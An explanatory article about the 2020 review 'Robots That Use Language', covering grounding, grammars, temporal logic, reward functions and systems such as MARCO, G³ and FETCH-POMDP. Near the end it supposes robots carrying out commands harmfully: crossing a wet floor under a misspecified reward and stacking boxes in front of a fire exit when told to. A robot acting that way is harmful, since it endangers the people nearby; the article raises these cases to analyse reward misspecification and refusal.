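# "Robots That Use Language", the 2020 Review by Tellex, Gopalan, Kress-Gazit and Matuszek

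## The review and the problem it surveys

*Robots That Use Language* is a review article by Stefanie Tellex, Nakul Gopalan, Hadas Kress-Gazit and Cynthia Matuszek about robots that understand or produce human language. The robots it covers follow directions down a corridor, fetch objects that a person describes, ask for help with furniture assembly and coach older people through physical exercises. It appeared in May 2020 in volume 3 of the *Annual Review of Control, Robotics, and Autonomous Systems* (pages 25–55), after an advance version went online on 31 January. Tellex and colleagues wrote it for robotics researchers who wanted to know what natural language processing, the computer processing of languages such as English, could do for them.

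All four authors work on interaction between robots and people, but they use different methods. Tellex, a computer scientist at Brown University, was previously technical lead of an MIT project on spatial language for robots that move about and handle objects. Brown has since promoted her, according to Brown CS News' *Stefanie Tellex Has Been Promoted To Full Professor* (2025). Gopalan took his doctorate at Brown in 2019 and was at the Georgia Institute of Technology when the review came out. His current profile, Arizona State University's *Nakul Gopalan*, describes methods for training robots from demonstrations and descriptions in words. Kress-Gazit, of Cornell University, has a background in formal methods, the mathematical techniques for stating what a system must do and guaranteeing that it does so. Carnegie Mellon University's *Formal Methods for Robotics in the Age of Big Data*, the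 notice for a talk she gave, describes her focus as generating robot controllers from high-level specifications. Matuszek founded the Interactive Robotics and Language laboratory at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC), and studies how robots can learn what words mean from the physical world.

### Why talk to a robot

Tellex and colleagues argue for language because robots were moving into homes, logistics and ordinary manufacturing spaces, where most people are not robotics experts. Keyboards and touch screens take training, and the interface has to become complicated to command complicated behaviour. Programming tools are more powerful but take a great deal of training. So does structured language, a restricted form of English that a machine can translate reliably; Kress-Gazit had co-written a 2008 paper on turning structured English into robot controllers. People already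 use ordinary language every day to direct one another, ask questions and get help. Tellex and colleagues conclude that an interface built on it would need very little user training and could still express complex tasks.

Tellex and colleagues think language works best for people who are untrained, who are under heavy mental load, or whose hands and eyes are busy. Their example is search and rescue, where a robot may have to deal with victims who have never seen its controls and are in no state to learn them. This is a general judgement, and the review reports no trial that compares speech with a touch screen on the same task.

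The convenience also makes the robot's task harder. The designer of a structured language decides in advance what each permitted sentence means, but when people speak freely, the robot has to work out what they mean. Much of this work is finding out which things in the room their words refer to.

### The grounding problem

Grounding means connecting a word or symbol to something the robot can sense or do. The term goes back to the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990) imagined someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every entry explains one string of unknown characters with another, so the reader never learns what any of them stands for. A computer that only rearranges symbols is in the same position.

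*A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) points out that translating the words into logic does not help, because logical formulas are also made of symbols. A programmer may read "apple(x)" and think of fruit, but for the machine it is a string of characters until someone connects it to a camera.

Harnad also warned that making that connection takes more than adding sensors, because the hard part is picking out the right things. To call an animal a horse, a system must respond to the features that horses share and mules lack, from every angle and distance. He proposed that the most basic symbols should name the outputs of detectors for such features, many of them learned from experience, and that more complex symbols could be built from these.

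Much of what roboticists do looks like this proposal, although Harnad was after a theory of the mind and they want a machine that fetches the right mug. Tellex and colleagues give five examples of words with a possible grounding for each:

| Words | Sensor or actuator | Possible grounding |
|---|---|---|
| "Turn left" | Wheels or legs | Rotate the steering actuators in opposite directions |
| "Red" | Camera | The label "red" from a colour classifier |
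| "This is a laptop" | Camera, with or without depth sensing | The label "laptop" from a classifier that chooses among many kinds of object |
| "Above you" | Range sensor | A location higher than the robot |
| "Hand me the orange mug on the left" | Robot arm and all the sensors above | All of the above together |

Different phrases need different kinds of grounding. Grounding "red" means choosing one label from a short list, while grounding "turn left" means commanding motors to move by some amount at some speed. The sentence about the mug needs both kinds, because the robot must recognise mugs, tell orange from other colours, work out what "on the left" covers, and then move its arm. It may also matter whether the speaker means their own left or the robot's, which a colour classifier can't determine.

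Speakers also leave some requirements unstated. If a person asks for a cup that has water in it, the robot should lift it without spilling, but the person won't say so because a human listener wouldn't need to be told. Tellex and colleagues count these requirements as part of what a command implies, so a robot that grounds each word correctly can still carry out the command badly.

### From "red block" to an action

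The review includes a diagram of a language-using robot, and its authors trace the phrase "red block" through it.

The phrase arrives through a microphone or as text. A language-processing module converts it into a semantic representation, which is the meaning of the words in a form a computer can operate on. For some robots this is just one item from a fixed list of actions. Here it is a logical expression:

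λx : block(x) ∧ red(x)

The symbol λ (lambda) marks x as a blank to be filled in, and ∧ means "and". When an object fills the blank, the whole expression is true if the object is a block and is red, and false otherwise.

The next step, grounding, is the first that depends on the robot's surroundings. It requires a world model, the robot's stored record of the objects around it, which its perception system supplies. Suppose the record contains a blue block, a red block and a red ball. The robot runs the test on each object, and only the red block passes. The phrase now has a grounded representation, which is a particular object at a particular place.

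That result goes to a decision-making module, which can choose a physical action, such as fetching the block, or a communicative one, such as asking "This red block?" A question would make sense if two red blocks had passed the test, or if the colour had been unclear in the camera image.

Tellex and colleagues say that many systems fit this framework, though plenty contain only some of the modules. The diagram makes it easy to see that the stages can fail separately. For example, a robot may translate "red block" perfectly into an expression and still bring the wrong object because its classifier mistakes orange for red.

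### Grammar and logic

"Red block" is two words long. For whole sentences a system needs some account of how the words fit together, and the traditional account is a grammar. The review's example is a context-free grammar, a set of rules for replacing one symbol with others, that covers a very small piece of English:

- VP → VB NP (a verb phrase is a verb followed by a noun phrase)
- NP → DT NN (a noun phrase is a determiner followed by a noun)
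- DT → the, a or an
- NN → block, ball or apple
- VB → grab or move

Applying the rules to "Grab an apple" produces a parse tree, a branching diagram of how the sentence breaks into parts. The verb phrase at the top splits into the verb "grab" and the noun phrase "an apple", which splits into "an" and "apple".

This small grammar generates 18 commands, some of them bad English ("grab an block"), and it cannot handle "grab the red block" because it has no adjectives. Ready-made parsers have much wider coverage, but many were trained on newspaper text, which contains few orders and few descriptions of where things are on a table. Tellex and colleagues note that such parsers do worse on robot commands as a result.

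The tree gives the order in which to combine meanings. For example, "red" contributes the test λx : red(x) and "block" the test λx : block(x). A rule for adjectives can then join the two with "and", which produces the expression from the diagram. Many robotics projects instead use combinatory categorial grammar, in which a word's dictionary entry holds both its grammatical role and its meaning. In both formalisms, a finite set of words and rules yields meanings for sentences that nobody wrote down beforehand.

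For "Grab an apple", the review gives this result in first-order logic, a language of properties, relations and quantifiers such as "there exists":

∃x(apple(x) ∧ grab(x))

The formula means that there is some x such that x is an apple and the robot is grabbing x. To use it, a designer has to ground both parts, for instance by linking "apple" to an object detector and "grab" to a routine that moves the arm.

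There is something odd about this formula as the meaning of an order. It describes a situation, and at the moment when the person speaks the description is false. The speaker wants the robot to make it true later. Temporal logic, which adds operators for time, can express that:

♦GrabApple

GrabApple becomes true when the robot grabs the apple, and the diamond means "eventually". A temporal formula is true or false of a whole sequence of states, whereas a first-order formula like the one above applies to a single moment. If GrabApple is false at the first two steps and true at the third, ♦GrabApple is true of the sequence. If the robot never grabs the apple, ♦GrabApple is false. The operator "always" can express what the robot must avoid, so a designer could write the unspoken condition that the cup of water not spill as "always not spilling".

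Temporal logics differ in whether they treat time as separate steps or as continuous, whether they follow a single course of events or a tree of possible ones, and whether they include probabilities. "Eventually" sets no deadline, so a robot that grabs the apple next week still satisfies the formula.

### Plans, policies and rewards

A formula can state a goal without specifying the movements that achieve it. *A Survey of Robotic Language Grounding* (Cohen, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a later review that Tellex co-wrote, illustrates this with the command "avoid the red room". The command can be represented as a short formula meaning "not in the red room" or as a list of moves: north, north, west, west, north, north. The formula applies to any building that has a red room, but the list works only for one layout and starting point. Someone reading the list also could not tell that it had anything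 to do with a red room.

Such a list is a plan, a sequence of actions worked out in advance. If there is a box in the corridor, the plan may fail at the third step. A policy is a rule that gives the robot's action in every possible state, so a robot that gets pushed off course can look up what to do in its new state. Tellex and colleagues write that a robot told to pick up a cup must produce a plan or a policy that ends in a stable grasp and a lift.

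Designers can also state a goal as a reward function, a rule that scores states or actions. A simple one for the apple would give one point to any state in which the gripper holds the apple and zero to the rest. The robot then searches for the plan or policy with the highest total score. As with a goal formula, the advantage is that the designer doesn't have to specify the route. The review describes a 2015 system in which a robot learned to turn English commands into reward functions and could then find a plan even when there were unexpected obstacles. Scores also come in degrees, so a designer can trade speed against spilled water, for example, whereas a plain logical formula is either true or false.

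### Understanding and generating language

The problem described so far is getting from words to the world, which Tellex and colleagues call language understanding. Their review also covers the reverse, language generation, in which the robot produces words to answer a question or ask for something.

Generating language poses problems that understanding it does not. If there are two red blocks on the table, asking "This red block?" is useful only if the robot also points or looks at one of them. "The red block near the cup" might work better if only one red block is near the cup and the listener can see the cup. The robot therefore has to predict how a person will ground its words. It also has to decide when a question is worth asking, because constant questions would annoy people.

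A robot that can both understand and produce language can hold a dialogue with a partner. In 2020 most of the research was on understanding. The review sorts the field first by technical method and then by direction of communication, and the second grouping shows this imbalance.

### What the review came too early for

The review appeared just before large language models (LLMs), the systems behind modern chatbots, reached robotics. In their list of related surveys, Cohen and colleagues describe it as work "predating LLMs' emergence". Tellex and colleagues give only a short introduction to deep learning, which trains large neural networks on a lot of data, and say that they do not survey those methods in detail. The networks they had in mind were mostly components of larger systems. Many robotics projects used one to translate English into a formal representation like those above, and used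 other software for the remaining stages of the diagram.

By the summer of 2026, researchers were using language models to control robots. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study, tested several models on robots that included a simulated humanoid and a real four-legged machine. Tellex does not think fluent text is enough to show intelligence. *Elephants Don't Write Sonnets* (2026), a post from her laboratory at Brown University, likens the models to very sophisticated calculators for words and rejects Alan Turing's idea that conversation through text alone is a sufficient test.

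## How the review classifies language-using robots

In their first classification, by technical method, Tellex and colleagues distinguish three groups: lexically grounded methods, learning methods and approaches centred on human–robot interaction.

### Three technical approaches

In a lexically grounded method, a designer decides what the basic words stand for before anyone speaks to the robot. Grammar and logic then combine the words, as they did for "red block". Defining words by hand is slow, so designers borrow from existing databases. WordNet, which arranges English words by meaning, can extend a few hand-made entries to many related nouns, and VerbNet does something similar for verbs.

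These systems can handle fairly subtle language, such as the "it" in "grab the apple, I want to eat it". Some represent the meaning of a command as a formula in temporal logic, which algorithms can turn into behaviour that provably satisfies the formula. This guarantee doesn't cover the translation from sentence to formula, so a robot that mistranslates a command will do the wrong thing. Wrong or missing translations are common with untrained users, who use words and constructions that the designer did not foresee.

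Learning methods start from examples, usually sentences paired with a record of what a robot sensed or did. The amount that the designer specifies by hand varies a lot. In some systems the designer supplies a formal language and the robot learns to translate English into it, much as translation software learns from paired English and Polish sentences. Matuszek worked on a system of this kind that could turn "drive until you reach the end of the hallway" into a program with a loop. In other systems the symbols come from the data. Matuszek and her co-workers showed that a robot can create symbols for colours and shapes from what its camera records.

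Learned systems cope better with untrained users' wording but offer few guarantees. They also depend on how closely the training data resemble the place where the robot will work. For example, the most widely used set of route instructions includes butterflies as landmarks, which most buildings don't have.

The interaction-centred approach covers work on the experience of people who talk with robots. Some of this work uses language to teach a robot other skills, for example by pairing a demonstration with a spoken description. Other projects include tutors for children and a tabletop arm that combined speech with pointing. The systems differ in what is fixed by hand. A robot that coached older people through exercises spoke from templates its designers had written, while the tabletop arm learned from unscripted gestures and speech. Tellex and colleagues think this approach often produces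 the most robust complete systems. Even so, a robot that ignores gestures, gaze or timing may frustrate its user.

### The MARCO route instructions

Researchers tried both lexically grounded and learning methods on one data set, so the two can be compared. The data set comes from *Walk the Talk* (2006), for which MacMahon, Stankiewicz and Kuipers had six people explore three virtual buildings and then write directions from memory. The buildings had patterned floors, pictures on the walls and furniture at the intersections. The six wrote 786 sets of directions, and 36 other people tried to follow them.

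MacMahon and colleagues also built a program, MARCO, to follow the same directions. It works in stages:

- A parser with a handcrafted grammar breaks each sentence into a verb and its arguments.
- A second module replaces the words with dictionary senses from WordNet. If MARCO has no entry for "futon", it looks for a broader term and finds "couch".
- A third module produces an action with conditions attached. "Turn to face the green hallway" becomes a turn that ends when a green path is in front.
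- An executor carries out the actions and compares what is visible with what the directions describe.

The executor also fills in steps the writer left out. Given "Take the blue path to the chair", MARCO first turns if the blue path lies to one side. If the path runs both ways and no chair is in view, it turns to look in each direction before setting off.

MARCO reached the destination on 61% of the 682 usable instructions, compared with 69% for people. On the directions that people rated best, the rates were nearly equal (84% and 85%). When MacMahon and colleagues disabled MARCO's ability to add turns and movements that the instructions left unstated, its overall rate fell to 28%, so most of its success came from spatial knowledge that the instructions did not contain.

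The test was easier than the full task because MARCO worked from parse trees that people had checked by hand, not from the output of its own parser. It also received its surroundings as a list of symbols, so it didn't have to recognise objects such as chairs in images.

About ten years later, Mei, Bansal and Walter (2015) used the same directions in *Listen, Attend, and Walk*, but without a grammar, dictionary or parser. They trained a long short-term memory network, a type of neural network for sequences, on pairs of sentences and actions. Its encoder converts each word into a list of numbers that also reflects the surrounding words. An aligner then weights the words by their relevance to the next step. A decoder combines the weighted words with what is visible ahead, to the left and to the right, and outputs an action. This repeats until the decoder outputs "stop".

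Mei and colleagues trained on two of the buildings and tested on the third. The network ended in the right position and facing the right way on 70% of single sentences, compared with 65% for the best earlier learning system they listed. They did not include MARCO in the comparison. On whole instructions, the network reached the destination only 26% of the time, or 30% when they also used the test building to decide when to stop training. Errors accumulate over several sentences, so a system that gets each sentence right 70% of the time, independently, will get five in a row right about 17% of the time. Many of the failures were near misses, and 72% of the routes ended within three intersections of the goal.

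On this data set, the handcrafted system handled untrained people's wording about twice as well as the network, which is not what the trade-off predicts. The hand-checked parses are part of the explanation. MARCO also had rules for recovering from gaps and mistakes, while the network had about 2,000 sentences to learn from. MARCO did not guarantee that it would reach its destination, either. The comparison does show how much handwork each system needed. MacMahon and colleagues had to write down what they knew about corridors and verbs, while Mei and colleagues achieved part of the same result from examples alone.

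### Grounding graphs

The Generalized Grounding Graphs framework, or G³, falls between these two designs. It uses a parser to find the structure of a sentence and learns from data what the words mean. *Generalized Grounding Graphs* (Kollar, Tellex and colleagues, 2017) gives the full account of the framework, which Tellex and others had been developing since about 2010.

Take a command to a robotic forklift: "Put the pallet on the truck." The parser splits the sentence into phrases, and the program builds a graphical model from them, which is a diagram of unknown quantities and the dependencies between them. The unknowns are the groundings, meaning the particular object, place, path or event that each phrase refers to. Every phrase also gets a factor, a function that scores how well the phrase fits a candidate:

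| Phrase | What its factor scores |
|---|---|
| "the pallet" | Whether a candidate object is a pallet |
| "the truck" | Whether a candidate object is a truck |
| "on" | Whether a candidate place is on that truck |
| "put" | Whether a candidate series of movements puts that object in that place |

The robot then looks for the set of groundings with the highest combined score:

Γ* = argmax over Γ of ∏ₘ p(φₘ = 1 | λₘ, γₘ₁, …, γₘₖ)

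Here λₘ is a phrase, the γs are the candidate groundings that its factor connects, and φₘ equals 1 when the phrase and groundings match. Γ is the whole set of groundings, and ∏ means the factors are multiplied together. The groundings are chosen jointly, so if two objects could both be the truck, the scores for "on" and "put" help decide between them.

The structure matters because commands with similar words can require different graphs. In "Go to the pallet on the truck", the phrase "on the truck" specifies which pallet to go to, not where to put it. The program builds a different graph for that command but can reuse the factor for "on".

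For the forklift, each factor is a classifier that adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability. One feature is true when the first object rests on the second and the phrase contains the word "on". Training gives that feature a high weight, and in this sense the robot learns what "on" means. The designers still wrote the underlying geometric tests by hand, 49 to 112 for each type of phrase. Combining these tests with the words in the training data gave 147,274 features. The robot also received labels such as "pallet" and "truck" for the objects around it.

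To get training data, Kollar and colleagues showed 22 videos of a simulated forklift to 45 people online, who typed the command they would give an expert driver. This produced 285 commands, including misspellings and one request to load the forklift onto the trailer. The researchers linked the phrases to objects and places by hand and used about 70% of the data for training. For the remaining commands, the program planned actions, and other people watched the resulting videos and judged whether they matched the commands.

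| Commands and method | Judged correct |
|---|---|
| People's commands with the original video | 91% |
| The 30 commands with the highest model confidence, hand-checked parses | 63% |
| The 30 commands with the highest model confidence, automatic parses | 54% |
| All test commands, hand-checked parses | 47% |
| All test commands, actions chosen at random | 28% |
| People's commands with an unrelated video | 11% |

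The 47% is probably the fairest single figure, though even that relies on corrected parses. Random choice scored as high as 28% because the program considered only a short list of sensible actions. G³ could not represent "the first crate" or "the second crate" because its factors could not compare members of a group. "Parallel" appeared only twice in the data, too seldom for the program to learn it. The gap between 63% and 47% is useful because a robot with a measure of its confidence can use it to decide when to ask before acting.

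### Who is communicating with whom

The review also classifies robots by the problem they address. In human-to-robot communication, people give robots commands or information about the world. Commands range from route directions to recipes. Recipes are harder than they look because they mention things that don't exist yet, such as the batter that forms only after someone mixes the flour and eggs. Giving robots information is less studied. One system added information from people to the robot's map of a building, and another used such information to update the robot's planning model.

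Both kinds depend on referring expressions, which are phrases that pick out one thing. A robot needs more than a camera to understand some of them. One person in a study described an object as "a small pyramid like the pharaohs lived in", and a set of route directions includes the phrase "a nice view".

In robot-to-human communication, robots make requests, ask questions and describe things. An early algorithm by Dale and Reiter used a symbolic description of the scene to choose phrases such as "the red cup". A later program learned to produce commentary on simulated soccer matches, and a storytelling robot used both gaze and words to hold a listener's attention.

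Two-way systems have to understand and produce language, keep track of the conversation, react quickly and allow for errors in their own sensing. GRACE, a robot with a hand-built grammar, served as an information kiosk at a 2004 conference. The CoBots, which run errands in an office building, learned commands such as "take me to the meeting room" partly through dialogue with the people who worked there.

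### Asking for a table leg

The review's best example of a robot making requests reuses G³ in reverse. *Asking for Help Using Inverse Semantics* (Tellex, Knepper and colleagues, 2014) describes a team of small robots that assembled an IKEA table. The job took 48 steps and about ten minutes without failures, but a failure occurred roughly every two minutes.

A motion-capture system tracks the parts, and the software compares their actual positions with the expected state before and after each step. If a robot should be holding a leg and isn't, the robots stop, and a hand-written model supplies an action a person could take to fix the problem. The robot then needs a sentence that will get the person to do it.

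A small grammar supplies the candidate sentences. The simplest method picks the one that best fits the intended action according to G³. This favours short sentences, because each extra phrase multiplies the score by another number no greater than one. "Give me the white leg" therefore always scores higher than "Give me the white leg that is on the black table", even when there are several white legs in the room.

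Inverse semantics instead scores a sentence by the chance that a listener will pick the intended action:

score = (total fit of the interpretations with the intended action) ÷ (total fit of all interpretations)

If "the white leg" fits three white legs equally well, the short request scores one third. Adding "on the black table" makes the other two legs fit less well and brings the score close to one. The method uses G³ to model the listener, so it works only to the extent that G³ matches how people interpret the words.

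The submitted draft of *Asking for Help Using Inverse Semantics* reports two tests. One was online, and people read a request and chose the matching action from five videos. They chose correctly 64% of the time with inverse semantics, 52% with the simpler G³ score, 47% with templates and 21% with "Help me", which is about chance. With requests that the researchers wrote by hand, they were correct 94% of the time. The templates were a weak baseline because they referred to parts by number ("Please hand me part 2"). Many of the remaining errors came from prepositions. For example, people confused the leg "near" the table with the one "under" it.

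The second test put 16 people in a room with the robots, eight for each way of asking, and gave them a separate assembly task to work on:

| Measure | "Please help me" | Inverse semantics | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help given without an error | 57.1% | 77.6% | 0.039 |
| Problem solved within 60 seconds | 70.3% | 80% | 0.174 |
| Average time to help, excluding handing over parts | 33.3 s | 25.1 s | 0.092 |

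Only the difference in errors meets the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. People who got a vague request could often try several things within the minute until one worked. Participants rated the robots with specific requests as clearly better at communicating their needs. This test had no template condition, so it shows that a specific request works better than a vague one, but not that a robot needs a model of its listener to produce a specific request. The experimenters also had to step in 19 times to prevent damage and 20 times for software faults. Some participants answered a request with a question, which the robots could not handle.

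### Crossing the two classifications

Tellex and colleagues present their classifications as independent views of the field, so the systems above should fit into a grid. Several of the placements are debatable:

| | Human to robot | Robot to human | Two-way |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lexically grounded** | MARCO | Dale and Reiter's algorithm | GRACE |
| **Learning** | Mei and colleagues' network; G³ | Soccer commentary; furniture assembly | CoBots |
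| **Interaction-centred** | Tabletop arm with speech and pointing | Storytelling robot | Exercise coach |

The columns separate the work fairly well because it is usually clear who is speaking, but the rows are less reliable. Tellex and colleagues say that much of the work belongs in more than one category. G³, for example, learns its word meanings but depends on a parser and hand-written features. The work on furniture robots could go in any row because it combines a fixed grammar, a learned model and a study of how people respond.

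The bottom row, interaction-centred work, overlaps with the other two by definition. Lexically grounded and learning methods differ in where word meanings come from, while interaction-centred work is defined by what the researchers want to find out. A robot built to study conversation still needs a source of word meanings, so it will also use one or both of the other methods. The exercise coach spoke from templates, but a later version could learn its sentences from data and still be interaction-centred. Treating the research aim as a third classification, separate from method and direction, would be more consistent.

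## Language as a way to give robots goals

*Robots That Use Language* has no section on goals. Tellex and colleagues mention what a command turns into only as they describe each system. Taken together, the systems turn a sentence into a sequence of actions, a condition to bring about (sometimes a formula in temporal logic), or a reward function. "Take the red chair to the blue room" could become any of them:

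| Form | What the robot stores | Who chooses the route |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence of actions | Go to the chair, push it north three squares, push it east two squares | The translation itself |
| Condition | ♦(the red chair is in the blue room) | A planner, which looks for any route that works |
| Reward function | 10 points when the red chair is in the blue room, minus 1 for each step | A planner, which looks for the route with the highest score |

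Tellex prefers the goal-based forms. In her August 2020 lecture, *Towards Complex Language in Partially Observed Environments*, she points out that a robot with a goal can make a new plan when an action fails, while a robot with only a list of actions has no way to recover.

### From commands to goals

Dzifcak and colleagues (2009) built a system of the second kind, in which a command becomes a condition. Their wheeled robot could carry out "go to the break room and report the location of the blue box". As Tellex and colleagues describe it, the word meanings in the robot's dictionary come from two formalisms, a temporal logic called CTL* and dynamic logic, which describes what is true after a program has run. The parser updates its analysis after every word, so it has a meaning for "go to the break room" before the speaker reaches "and report". The result goes to a planner as a goal. In simplified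 form, the goal might be:

♦(at the break room ∧ ♦ reported the location of the blue box)

The inner "eventually" means that the report comes after the arrival. Neither the formula nor the sentence specifies who should receive the report or whether the box is in the break room. The review gives no success rate for this system, so the system is best read as a demonstration that the design works.

The review's example for reward functions is *Grounding English Commands to Reward Functions* (2015), by MacGlashan, Babes-Vroman and colleagues, including Tellex. They trained their system on commands paired with demonstrations of the commands being carried out. The commands help to identify the goal, because a demonstration alone is ambiguous. A robot that pushes a chair into the blue room might be delivering the chair, or it might just be going to the room with a chair in the way.

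MacGlashan and colleagues connected the words to rewards using IBM Model 2, an early statistical method for translating between human languages. It learns which words tend to be translations of each other and which positions in the two sentences tend to correspond. Here the two languages are English and a small set of symbols for describing reward functions. Given a new command, the robot finds a reward function that fits the words and passes it to a planner. The designers supply the symbols, so the robot can only be given goals that those symbols can express.

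MacGlashan and colleagues showed that the learned model worked in new environments and on a robot with different actions from the one used in training. Stored action sequences would be hard to transfer between such robots, since a robot with legs cannot carry out "roll forward". A later system from Brown, described in *Learning to Parse Natural Language to Grounded Reward Functions* (Williams, Gopalan and colleagues, 2018), also turned commands into rewards for reaching a goal state. Its parser had an F1 score of 0.82 on 23 tasks, where 1 means no wrong or missing translations.

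People also give commands at different levels of detail. A person may tell a robot to go to the red room, or to go south, south, south. Arumugam and colleagues (2017) replaced the older translation method with a neural network that predicts two things from a command, the reward function and the level of detail at which to plan. Tellex illustrates the benefit with the International Space Station, since NASA partly funded the work. A robot needs to understand rooms to manage a large, complicated place, and small steps to move forward a little and stop. The system handled both kinds of command in a simple world of coloured rooms. When someone in the audience asked about adjusting a picture frame by small degrees, Tellex said that was still wishful thinking.

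Some commands are about the route rather than the destination, and these are hard to express as a simple reward function. *A Tale of Two DRAGGNs* (2017), also from Brown, makes this point about commands that name explicit actions. "Go through the yellow room to the blue room" poses a similar problem. If the reward depends only on where the robot is now, a robot in the blue room gets the same score whichever way it came. Storing the robot's whole history would solve this but would make planning far too slow. Tellex's group translated such commands into temporal logic and used the formula to decide what the robot must remember. In this example, it needs only one yes-or-no entry for whether it has been in the yellow room.

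### A blocked corridor and a wet floor

In a constructed example, a person gives a robot a goal by telling it to go to the kitchen. The robot earns 10 points for reaching the kitchen and loses 1 for each step. The short route takes six steps and a detour takes eight.

| Situation | Robot with a stored six-step sequence | Robot with the reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Short route is clear | Arrives | Takes the short route (10 − 6 = 4) |
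| Something blocks the short route | Fails at the obstacle | Takes the detour (10 − 8 = 2) |
| Short route is open but crosses a wet floor that the speaker wanted the robot to avoid | Crosses the wet floor | Crosses the wet floor, because 4 is more than 2 |

The second row shows the advantage that MacGlashan and colleagues wanted. *From Language to Goals* (Fu, Korattikara and colleagues, 2019) illustrates it with two mazes. The same reward is correct in both, but an agent that follows a policy copied from one maze runs into a wall in the other.

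In the third row, the reward-driven robot does no better than the stored sequence. It has found the best plan for the reward it was given, but that reward doesn't account for the wet floor. A penalty of more than 2 for crossing the wet patch would fix this, since the short route would then score less than the detour. Someone still has to think of the penalty and choose its size. The other reward values also reflect choices that the person giving the command never stated. If the only open route took 11 steps, the trip would score −1 and the robot would do better by staying where it was, though "go to the kitchen" sets no limit on the length of the trip.

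Avoiding the wet floor is an unstated requirement, like not spilling the water in the review's cup example. Tellex and colleagues don't explain how a robot could find such requirements in general. A designer can add "always not spilling" to the dictionary entry for "lift", but then also has to think of the requirements that come with hot soup, sleeping babies and wet floors.

Translating a command into temporal logic doesn't remove this difficulty, even when every word is translated correctly. A robot that leaves a trail of water through the house on its way to the kitchen still satisfies "eventually in the kitchen." The guarantee covers only the formula, which may leave out much of what the speaker intended.

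The review also doesn't discuss when a robot should refuse a command. The robots it describes ask for clarification when they are confused and for help when they are stuck, but a clear command can still be a bad one. For example, if someone tells a robot to stack boxes in front of a fire exit, better grounding makes the robot more likely to block the exit.

### Treating the person's goal as unknown

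In a lecture seven months after the review went online, Tellex offered a more general way to think about what a speaker wants. It starts from the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a mathematical model of an agent that can't see everything it needs to know. The model has states, actions, observations that give partial information about the state, and a reward. The next state depends only on the current state and the action.

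Tellex divides the state into the physical world and the person's mental state, which includes what the person wants. The robot can't observe the mental state directly, so it uses speech and gestures as evidence about it, much as it would use range sensor readings as evidence about a wall. The robot is rewarded for doing what the person wants. Asking a question is also an action, and it is useful because the robot learns about the person's mental state from the answer.

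Her group tried this on a robot that hands over objects, using a model they called FETCH-POMDP. The robot keeps a probability for each object on the table and updates it as the person speaks and points:

new probability of object o ∝ p(words | o) × p(gesture | o) × old probability of o

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and the robot rescales the results so that they add up to one. Multiplying the two middle terms assumes that the person's words and pointing are independent once they have an object in mind. The language part was a crude list, written by the researchers, of words that people might use for each object. For pointing, they first drew a line along the person's arm, but a line from the eyes to the hand worked much better. When the person stops pointing, the probabilities slowly move back towards equal, because the person may have changed their mind.

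The robot can use the same calculation to decide whether to ask a question. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it gains 10 points for handing over the right object, loses 10 for the wrong one and loses 1 for asking. Two markers lie side by side, and the robot gives one of them a 60% probability of being the right one. Handing it over has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Asking "This one?" first is worth 9, if the person answers clearly. Handing the marker over without asking is better only when the robot is more than 95% certain. At 98%, for example, it is worth 9.6.

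Sixty people tried the robot in a study that compared this method with never asking and always asking. Tellex reports that the robot was 25% faster and more accurate with this method than with the alternatives. She had expected that always asking might be the most accurate, but unnecessary questions confused people who were standing close and pointing at the object, and more questions meant more answers that the robot could misunderstand.

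In a survey afterwards, 38% of the participants thought the robot understood phrases such as "to the left of", although it only matched keywords. Tellex thinks the pointing worked so smoothly that people credited the words. This is a good result for the interface, but worrying for anyone who relies on people to notice what a robot has missed, because someone who believes the robot understood "left" has little reason to check.

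The set of possible goals in this study was also very small. The robot had to work out which object on a table the person wanted, and the designers had listed all the possibilities. To infer that a person wants it to reach the kitchen and avoid the wet floor, a robot would need a much larger set. A robot only asks about differences that its model contains, so if the model had no entry for wet floors, the robot would be certain of the command and wouldn't ask. The model also gives the robot no reason to refuse, because a robot rewarded for doing what the person wants would block the fire exit if the person really wanted that.

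During the lecture, someone asked how this differed from cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from someone's behaviour. In the cooperative version, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016, a person and a robot share one reward function but only the person knows it, so the robot must learn it while helping. Tellex replied that she knew inverse reinforcement learning but not the cooperative version. She liked the older method's focus on goals but disliked its usual low-level numerical rewards. She preferred conditions such as "the cup is on the table", which are true in some states and false in others.

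The main difference is probably that cooperative inverse reinforcement learning treats the person as a second decision-maker, who may deliberately act in a way that teaches the robot. The person may choose their words with the robot's likely reaction in mind, while the robot models the person, and so on. Tellex said that the mathematics of writing out this recursion is "horrible" and that researchers often use a simpler model of the person instead. FETCH-POMDP does this by treating the person as a noisy source of words and gestures. Both approaches share the central idea that the robot should be uncertain about its own goal, which Tellex seems to have reached from the problem of understanding speech.

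### Learning what nobody said

Two recent systems from Andreea Bobu's laboratory at MIT use large language models to try to infer unstated requirements. One of them, *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025), combines instructions with demonstrations. A robot arm carries a mug of coffee past a table, a laptop and a person. If someone guides the arm in a curve around the laptop, the curve might mean "avoid the laptop", "stay near the person" or "move in curves". An instruction can clarify which of these matters when the demonstration alone does not.

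The robot's state consists of 19 numbers for the position and rotation of its gripper and the positions of the things around it. A language model reads the instruction and marks each number as relevant or irrelevant. For "Stay away from the laptop", the positions of the gripper and the laptop matter and the person's doesn't. Training then minimises a total of two terms:

loss = misfit with the demonstrations + λ × change in the reward when irrelevant numbers change

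To calculate the second term, the program adds random noise to an irrelevant number and checks whether the reward changes. The weight λ sets how much this term counts. The penalty worked despite the language model's mistakes in marking which numbers were relevant. Even with clear instructions, about a fifth of the numbers it marked as relevant were not. Deleting the numbers marked irrelevant would be simpler, but it worked poorly with these mistakes.

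When the instruction is vague, a language model compares the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points. If the person says only "Stay away" and the demonstrated path bends away from the table, the model can fill in "from the table". It did this correctly for 76.4% of vague instructions, whereas a random guess would be right a third of the time for a missing object and half the time for a missing relation (close or away). The test covered only preferences about a single object.

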